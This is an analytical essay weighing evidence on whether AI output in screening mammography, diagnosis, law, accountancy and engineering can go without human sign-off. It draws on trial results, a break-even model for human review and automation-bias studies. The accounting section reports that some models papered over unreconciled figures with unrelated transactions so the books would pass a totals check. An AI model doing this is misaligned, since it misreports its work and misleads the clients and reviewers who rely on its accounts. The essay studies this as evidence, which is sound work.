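A study of Google's mammography system does well on most of these points. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared the system alone with the first radiologist to read each scan, using 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in the UK's National Health Service. The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months, so cancers that everyone had missed at screening could still count. The system flagged 54.1% of cancers (its sensitivity), against 43.7% for the first reader. Both figures look low, presumably because some of the cancers were barely visible, or absent, when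 the scan was taken. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women (its specificity), against 95.2% for the first reader. That is about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, but the difference was within the 5% margin the researchers had set in advance, so the system's specificity counted as non-inferior.

Those mammograms came from an archive. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a scan. A hospital that had relied on the archive results and used the system unsupervised would have had the wrong threshold.

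### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

The largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI, which ran in Sweden with public and charitable funding. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard Swedish practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI system, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the system to help detect suspicious areas.

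The Lancet published the trial's main results in January 2026. The detection figures below come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, as reported in the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
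| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (generally over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |

The primary outcome was the interval cancer rate. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported screening as non-inferior if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the standard rate. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly met its target, since the top of that range is below 1.20. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference. About 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group had interval cancers.

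The choice of a 20% margin is a matter of judgement. At the standard rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, it would allow about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

The improvement in sensitivity also needs some care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

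Most of the gain came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. If every additional cancer would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening round, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much as detections rose. Some of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced later, and some might never have harmed anyone, but the formula counts them all as successes. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which is reassuring because in-situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

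In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI system determined how many radiologists read each one and helped them read it, but it never cleared a woman by itself. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. The trial is therefore good evidence against requiring two radiologists for every mammogram, but it provides no evidence against requiring one.

### AITIC: no radiologist for low-risk scans

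A Spanish trial, AITIC, went further. Its researchers, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, let the same version of Transpara clear low-risk scans with no human reading at all. Two radiologists read the remaining scans with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), published in Nature Medicine in March, reports the results for 31,301 women:

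- Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%.
- The cancer detection rate rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.
- The recall rate, the share of women called back for further examination, rose by 14.8% and failed its non-inferiority test.

Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5%. He writes that this achieved non-inferiority, but according to the trial's abstract it did not. Across the trial, the difference comes to roughly 220 more women recalled and 31 more cancers found, or seven more recalls for each additional cancer. Standard reading recalled seven to eight women for each cancer found, so the additional recalls were about as productive. A screening service might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it would need enough staff to examine the additional women.

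Those additional recalls and the additional cancers must all come from the remaining third or so of scans, which radiologists read with AI support. A scan that the AI clears never leads to a recall. The 15.2% increase therefore mostly reflects how people perform when working with AI, and the failed recall test is not evidence against letting the system clear scans alone.

Unsupervised use should be judged by the number of cancers in the scans the AI clears, and the best available source on this has an interest in the result. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. In 91% of the AI strategy's misses, only one of the two radiologists in the standard procedure had spotted the cancer, so most were probably hard to see. The counts may leave out some kinds of miss, because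 they imply that the AI strategy found 43 more cancers than standard reading, while the detection rates imply about 31. Even if all 11 cancers were in cleared scans, that would be about one in every 1,800 scans cleared.

AITIC used a paired design, applying both strategies to the same women's scans rather than assigning women to separate groups. Chance differences between groups of women therefore cannot explain the result, and the researchers can identify which cancers one strategy found and the other missed. This lets them learn a lot from a trial less than a third of the size of MASAI.

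But a paired trial cannot show what happens to women who rely on the AI strategy alone. The 11 cancers are known only because standard reading found them. A cancer that both strategies missed appears in neither count until it causes symptoms, and then it counts equally against both, so the trial cannot provide a separate rate of interval cancers, MASAI's primary outcome, for each strategy. It also shows little about how radiologists would behave if the AI's clearance were final and they saw only suspicious scans. A randomised trial of the same AI strategy would answer these questions, but some participants would have to go without a human reader.

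The results also varied by type of scan. Among the roughly 17,300 women who had ordinary digital mammography, recall rose by 1.3 percentage points and detection by 1.6 per 1,000. The other 14,000 or so had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. In this group, workload fell by 65.5% while detection and recall stayed about the same. A service that uses tomosynthesis could therefore expect most of the saving in workload without the additional recalls, but it would find no more cancers than before.

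Another paired trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI reading every scan alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI was non-inferior to two radiologists, finding 98% as many cancers (confidence interval 93% to 104%). With this trial and the Google study, screening mammography has the best evidence for unsupervised AI of the tasks considered here. But regulators have cleared Transpara only as an aid to physicians, and autonomous use remains investigational, according to ScreenPoint's own article.

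### MAI-DxO: difficult diagnoses in simulation

Reading a mammogram is a narrow task with few possible answers. Diagnosis is much more open-ended, because a doctor must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Microsoft's study of a system called MAI-DxO, published in Science in October 2026, is the most prominent test of AI on such open-ended work.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues built a benchmark, *SDBench*, from 304 unusually difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine and a separate set of more typical emergency cases. The doctor or AI system being tested receives a short summary that does not give away the diagnosis. It can then ask questions or order tests, and a language model called the gatekeeper answers from the full case file. Once the doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, a second language model scores it from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts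 as correct.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very difficult cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The reported advantage over physicians depends heavily on the conditions under which they are tested. The system scored 2.3 times as high as physicians who had reference materials, which any doctor can use at work, and 3.8 times as high as those who did not. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, described the system as four times as accurate as generalists. Even the fairer comparison differs somewhat from ordinary practice, because a generalist would normally refer a baffling patient to a specialist, and the study compared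 MAI-DxO with individual physicians, not specialist teams.

The physicians scored a surprisingly low 47% on typical emergency cases, but they had only a text exchange with a language model. The cases come from hospital records, so the correct answers presumably rest on what the treating clinicians eventually concluded. Those clinicians could examine the patient, consult colleagues and wait to see how the illness developed, so the score probably doesn't mean that hospitals misdiagnose half of such patients.

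A simulation of this kind leaves out several other things that matter for a sign-off rule:

- The gatekeeper answers in clinical language. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and describe symptoms in their own words, and somebody has to turn that into a medical history.
- If a doctor or system orders a test that the original clinicians never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. In the 2025 version, physicians reviewed 508 gatekeeper responses, flagged only eight as potentially problematic and found none that leaked the diagnosis. But real test results can be misleading in ways that invented ones probably are not.
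- The journal's cases are by selection serious or puzzling. They cannot show how often a system would find a rare disease in someone who has a cold.
- The study did not follow any patients, so it did not measure whether better diagnoses would have led to better treatment.

Microsoft built the system, the benchmark and the models' marking instructions, but it has released the benchmark's code so others can check the results. It also tried to rule out that the models had memorised published cases. In the 2025 version, the researchers set aside 56 recent cases during development, many of them published after the models' training had ended.

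Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a study in *Science* in April that included records from real emergency department cases. The AI model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, identifies the model as OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024. Current systems are considerably stronger, so published medical research may understate what AI can do now.

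Researchers will next test MAI-DxO with real patients in emergency waiting rooms at the same Boston hospital, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Physicians will assess the patients independently, which would make this a much better test of standalone performance than the simulation.

### Law, accountancy and engineering

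Outside medicine, the evidence is much weaker. Researchers have mostly graded documents, and few have followed what happened after somebody relied on one.

Law has the best direct comparisons. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, gave legal AI tools and lawyers the same tasks in its *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025. The best tool scored 94.8% on questions about documents, against 70.1% for the lawyers. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract), scoring 79.7% against 65% for the best tool. In October 2025 the company published a similar comparison for legal research. Four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%.

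The lawyers are a reasonable comparison group, but the sample of products is weaker because vendors chose whether to take part. LexisNexis, one of the largest legal publishers, withdrew its product from the February report before publication. The research scores combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer, so a score of 78% does not mean that 22% of the answers were wrong. An average score also does not show how often the documents contain serious errors, such as invented cases, which is what a lawyer would most need to know before filing one unread.

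*Can LLMs Do Accounting?*, published in July 2025 by the accounting software company Penrose, gave AI models a year of real financial records from a software business, had them close the books month by month, and compared the results with an accountant's. The best models were very close in the first few months. But each month's accounts start from the previous month's, so mistakes accumulated, and by the end of the year some balances were off by more than 15%. When figures did not reconcile, some models found unrelated transactions to make them match. Those accounts would have passed a check that only confirmed the totals agreed. The test covered one company's books, and models have improved a great deal since, but a high score on a single month would still be poor evidence of how well a model would do over a year.

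OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covered 44 occupations, including all three professions. Experienced professionals compared AI output with a human expert's work on the same task, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's output as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 model. Progress has been fast, and the blind comparison is a strong design, but the main results rest on only five tasks per occupation, which is far too few to judge any one profession. The graders also recorded which document they preferred, and a client may prefer a polished report with a hidden mistake to a plain, correct one.

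Evidence is thinnest for engineering. *GDPval* included mechanical and industrial engineers but not civil or structural engineers, whose drawings commonly need a seal. No published trial seems to have compared the safety of complete AI designs with that of designs by ordinary licensed engineers. Such a trial would be hard to run because structures rarely fail, and those that do may take decades. Instead of waiting for failures, researchers could have independent engineers review both sets of designs, or simulate extreme loads. Until then, the technical justification for requiring an engineer's seal on AI work remains largely untested, even if models score well on engineering exam questions.

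### Open-ended work and consistency

The most capable general models still fall short on some professional work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and had people grade the results. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Epoch's index of benchmarks would not have predicted this gap, since the two models score about the same on it.

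This is a demanding standard, and a draft that scores 82% could still save an employee a lot of time. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. But the kinds of failure matter for anyone hoping to remove the human check. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about replacing a human reviewer with another AI model.

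Epoch's results are consistent with the mammography trials because the tasks differ. Reading a mammogram leads to a decision about whether to recall the patient, and it eventually becomes clear whether that decision was right. A research report can't be checked against a correct answer, and deciding what matters is a large part of writing one. Many of the documents professionals sign are more like the report. In a tax opinion or a structural assessment, for example, someone must decide which facts are relevant before working out what follows from them.

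Even on simple questions, a model with a high average score can be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

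For someone who uses each answer once, the single-try figure is still the better estimate of how often the system will be wrong. The lower figure shows that the models sometimes failed on questions they could also answer correctly. If they had failed only on a fixed set of hard questions, the two scores would have been nearly equal. This inconsistency makes it harder to let the system handle the easy cases and send the rest to people, as AITIC did, because nobody can be sure which cases are easy for the system. A licensing examination would also be less informative for AI than for a person, who can usually solve a problem again after solving it once.

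The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its error rates do not carry over to ordinary work. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This is a particular concern for general models that read engineering drawings or medical scans, but less so for specialised software like Transpara, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of real images.

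### Evidence by task

In the table below, "strong" means researchers compared the system's own decisions with ordinary practice on real patients or clients as the cases arose. "Partial" means the evidence comes mainly from archives, simulations or graded answers, or covers only part of the task. "None" means no test described here supports unsupervised use, either because the systems fell short or because nobody has tested the complete task. The ratings cover only the system's performance.

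| Task | Main evidence | Support for unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing low-risk screening mammograms | AITIC | Strong for cancers found at screening, but none yet for interval cancers |
| Reading every screening mammogram without a radiologist | ScreenTrustCAD and the Google study | Partial |
| Diagnosing a patient from records or a text exchange | MAI-DxO and the Harvard study | Partial |
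| Examining and treating a patient | No test of the complete task | None |
| Answering legal research questions | Vals AI, October 2025 | Partial |
| Preparing and filing a court document | No test of the complete task | None |
| Keeping a company's accounts for a year | Penrose | None, because errors accumulated |
| Giving an audit opinion | No test of the complete task | None |
| Producing a structural design that needs a seal | No test of the complete task | None |
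| Open-ended research and analysis | Epoch AI | None, because no model met the staff standard |

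## Whether human review removes errors or adds them

As an AI system improves, its reviewer has fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to overrule a correct output. The same reviewer may therefore reduce errors overall with one version of a system and increase them with the next.

### The break-even error rate

A short calculation shows where help turns into harm. It uses three quantities:

- e, the system's error rate;
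- c, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects;
- f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils.

Without review, the error rate is e. With review, the reviewer misses some of the system's errors, which make up e(1 − c) of all outputs, and adds new ones by spoiling (1 − e)f. The total is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Review helps only if this total is less than e. Subtracting e(1 − c) from both sides leaves

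(1 − e)f < ec.

In other words, the reviewer must spoil fewer outputs than he or she corrects. Adding ef to both sides gives f < e(c + f), and dividing by c + f gives

e > f / (c + f).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If the system's error rate is below it, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of a system's errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs. For every 1,000 outputs, the results are:

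| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 19.8 | 25.8 |

With the worse system, review cuts the error rate from 10% to 7.8%. With the better one, it raises the error rate from 1% to 2.58%. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the system's own rate is 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%.

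This treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed system error does five times as much harm as a spoiled output, perhaps because the spoiled output only leads to an unnecessary test. Each correction then counts five times, and the condition becomes

e > f / (5c + f) = 0.02 / 2.02,

or about 1%. But a spoiled output isn't always the lesser harm. A radiologist who dismisses a correct cancer flag does as much damage as a system that misses the cancer.

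These figures are invented, but both sides can use the formula. Critics of sign-off rules can point out that if the system keeps improving and the reviewer does not, a reviewer who sometimes spoils correct outputs will eventually do more harm than good. Defenders can reply that this point may be a long way off. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils only one correct output in 1,000 has a break-even rate of 0.25%. The disagreement is largely about the real values of c and f, which researchers can measure.

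Those values may also change as the system improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI were less careful in evaluating CVs and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If reviewers relax like this, c falls along with e. They may also overrule the system less often, so f could fall too. If a reviewer approves everything, c and f are both zero, and the results are the same as those of the system alone.

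Such a reviewer still costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition for when review is worth its cost: the chance of an error must exceed the error rate after review by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. For example, if 1% of figures are still wrong after review, a check costs $5 and a wrong figure costs $500, review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 2%. The threshold therefore differs between a minor entry and one that could cost a client thousands.

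Even a check that catches every error may take more time than it saves. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial statements drafted by AI. A full check caught every planted error but took a notional 27 minutes. Each missed error wasted a notional ten hours, so checking everything saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When the model had the true error rate, it mostly checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. A human reviewer would need to know the system's error rate to do the same.

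### Automation bias

Automation bias lowers c because reviewers accept outputs they should reject. Fear of being blamed for overruling a correct system may have the same effect.

Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in two rounds 14 days apart. The order of the rounds was random. The researchers told the clinicians beforehand that the AI made mistakes, and the screen showed the AI's confidence in each diagnosis.

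AI assistance raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes with the AI's help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had read the scan correctly alone but misread it when shown an incorrect AI diagnosis. The researchers attributed all 132 to automation bias. That count is probably a little high, because people who read a difficult scan twice sometimes change their minds without prompting. The clinicians were unaware of the effect. All 20 the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

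Despite the 45.5% figure, the study is good evidence for human review, at least for this system. The AI was wrong in 9.1% of readings, while the clinicians working with it were wrong in only 3.6%. They rarely overruled the AI when it was right, and they reached the right answer in about two thirds of the cases where it was wrong, though automation bias kept them from doing better still.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.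 For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The values of c and f follow from the published results of both studies:

| Reviewers | c | f | Break-even error rate | System's error rate in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 67% | 0.7% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Very experienced radiologists reading mammograms | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% | 30% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% | 30% |
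| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% | 30% |

By this calculation, the very experienced radiologists did about as well as the suggestions alone, and their less experienced colleagues did worse. But f is probably misleadingly high for mammograms. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist who chose a neighbouring one counted as wrong even if the patient would have received the same care. Experience mainly helped radiologists notice bad suggestions, and made little difference to how often they rejected good ones.

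These results also don't show how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 misleading scans without a suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study that made this comparison, published in July 2026 by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly shorter and less frequent fixations on these scans.

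The readers sometimes overruled the tool. When it marked something that was harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% unaided. They seem to have been better at questioning a mark than at questioning the absence of one. If this result holds in larger studies (this one included only 14 missed cancers), human review will be weakest for patients whom a system wrongly clears, and they have the most to lose from a weak review.

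### Overruling and rewriting good work

People can also trust a system too little. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI model alone outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but giving them its results did not improve their performance on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who leads the team, blames "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's results less weight than they deserved.

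Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found something similar with written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through up to six cases each, either with a language model and ordinary reference materials or with the reference materials alone. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. One proposed explanation is that the physicians had little practice prompting it.

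The break-even formula is harder to apply to documents, because a document isn't simply right or wrong. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that a text can mislead by omitting or overemphasising evidence even if every statement in it is true. Without an agreed standard of correctness, nobody can calculate e, c or f. Researchers usually ask experts to grade such work instead.

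Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used expert grades to study how people's work changes as the AI models they use improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online, did tasks such as revising a financial report, interpreting a statistical test or evaluating vendor contracts. Merali randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Peers with more than five years' experience graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of at least 5 doubled a participant's pay from $15 to $30. For tasks that required only analysis and writing, graders also marked the models' own answers:

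| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People using weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0–6.0 |
| People using the strongest models | about 4.3 |

So people improved the weaker models' work and made the strongest models' work worse. Training a model with ten times as much computing power raised its own grade by about half a point but had no detectable effect on the grades of people using it. Merali concludes that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, and that they lower the quality of much better work towards their own level. Another possible explanation is that many participants used only parts of the models' answers. Participants rated their use of the model at 3.59 out of 5 on average.

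Some of the tasks resemble licensed work, since a lawyer might evaluate the same contracts and an accountant might revise the same report. But the participants needed only a year's experience and a salary above $40,000 to take part, the average task took about 26 minutes, and nobody would sue them over a mistake. A specialist whose own work would earn a 6 might well improve a draft graded 5.

The participants also produced their own work with access to a chatbot, rather than reviewing finished work as a sign-off rule requires. A reviewer who receives a finished draft can preserve its quality by approving it unchanged, and a busy professional has good reason to do so. The experiment more closely matches engineering rules on responsible charge, which require the engineer to take part throughout and not just inspect the result. If Merali's finding holds for engineers, those rules could lower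 the quality of designs from a very capable system. An experiment on sign-off itself would give licensed professionals finished AI work to approve, amend or reject, and compare the final versions with the originals.

### Averages across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on human–AI collaboration. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* explains that the result depended on which was better alone. The combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of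 the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), covering 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. They found nearly the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain some errors. But such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the 2024 result by chance.

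Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update include a test of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI improves people's performance, which is useful for a hospital deciding whether to buy it, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. A study of AI assistance therefore can't show that a sign-off rule reduces errors unless it includes that test.

The averages also hide very large differences between experiments and combine many ways of working together, of which approving a finished output is only one. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to doubt that a reviewer always helps, but it can't show whether a particular reviewer helps with a particular system. Some results are close to neutral. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, another meta-analysis, reports a sensitivity of 89% for AI alone, 88% for people with AI and 83% for people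 alone, with almost identical specificity. Only three studies tested people with AI, so the one-point difference means nothing. But on these figures AI raised the readers to roughly its own level, and the readers added little to the AI.

### Too little time

Most of these experiments gave people enough time to do the task properly. Professionals often have less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the constraint as

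V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewer time available. (C here has nothing to do with the c in the break-even formula.) If V × L is greater than C, reviewers must either skip some outputs or hurry. Patent examiners have faced this problem for years. When a promotion leaves an examiner with fewer hours for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

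Skipping outputs at random leaves the break-even rate unchanged, but hurrying can raise it. Suppose the reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs reads only a random 40% of the outputs and approves the rest unread. Then c falls to 16% and f to 0.8%, so the break-even rate is still 4.8%, though review does less good with a poor system and less harm with an excellent one. Hurrying is worse if it makes errors harder to notice but leaves the reviewer just as likely to reject something correct. If c halved and f stayed the same, the break-even rate would rise to about 9%.

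The Los Angeles Superior Court provides an example of hurried review that doesn't involve AI. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. Court staff manually review up to 30,000 such requests a year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's attorneys have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. The researchers' law student assistants took about 14 minutes per case.

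They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% needed amendments before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court rejected none for failing the requirements the researchers examined. The law required a qualified person to check each case, but this clearly had not ensured a careful check.

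AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, make human review harder because they produce so much material to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly authorise an agent's next step stop paying attention to what they are approving. The paper cites research in which experienced software developers relied on shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

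Reading only the AI's summary is a similar shortcut, and it prevents a reviewer from noticing what the summary leaves out. Omissions are hard to catch even with the full text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. If they caught 30% of errors and spoiled 2% of correct messages, the break-even error rate would be about 6%. Summaries also may not save time. In an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, described by Worledge and colleagues, AI summaries of legal complaints did not improve the students' speed or the quality of their work. Highlighting the relevant passages in the original text cut their time by 30% with no measurable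 loss of quality.

### Better ways to review

Defenders of sign-off rules can fairly object that much of this evidence concerns badly designed review. An employer could raise c, lower f or do both by improving the design, which would lower the break-even rate. Some proposed improvements have worked much better than others.

Giving reviewers evidence they can check is the most promising change to the interface. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for default judgments that recommends whether to find each requirement met and links each recommendation to highlighted passages in the court file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On most requirements they were more accurate than the assistant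 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The largest gains came where students had to search many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment. Checking such a fact is much quicker than finding it, so a reviewer can confirm a correct answer or reject a wrong one without repeating the search. A structural engineer verifying a design may have no single passage to check it against. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what the court's attorneys have, and they might not have caught as many mistakes in four. Links to sources can also mislead people who don't follow them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

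Explanations have a weaker record. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports a randomised study of how clinicians diagnose hospital patients, in which explanations of an AI model's output did not meaningfully protect them from a biased model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but they measured the gain against people working alone. Explanations could produce that gain simply by persuading people to accept the answers of a system that is usually right.

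Training and warnings have limits too. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. The researchers inserted serious errors into its suggestions for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the rest. The course may have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, but it did not fully protect those who took it. In an account by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing radiologists how confident the AI is in each result. The Beijing researchers showed clinicians the AI's confidence and warned them not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses, yet the AI misled them most often when its stated confidence was only 25%.

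Reviewers could instead form an opinion before seeing the AI's result, as Germany's lung screening ordinance requires. The Nottingham study supports this indirectly, because when reading unaided, readers found 71% of the cancers the tool had missed. Recording those findings before seeing the tool's result would have preserved them only if the readers had then stuck to them, which they might not have done. Reading everything unaided first also gives up most of the time that AI could save, and it relies on skills that may fade with long use of AI. None of the experiments described here tested the complete sequence of an unaided reading, the AI's result and a final decision.

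The Beijing researchers proposed almost the reverse, which is to withhold the AI's diagnosis when it is more likely to mislead than to help. They found this to be true of 16 of the 200 scans. In a simulation that replaced the clinicians' assisted readings of those scans with their unaided ones, cases of automation bias fell by 41.7%, while useful corrections fell by only 3.2%. Total mistakes fell by 8.6%. The researchers chose the scans using the same data they used in the simulation, so the benefit might be smaller with new patients. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar method in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, partly because AI predictions can be less accurate for some groups of patients.

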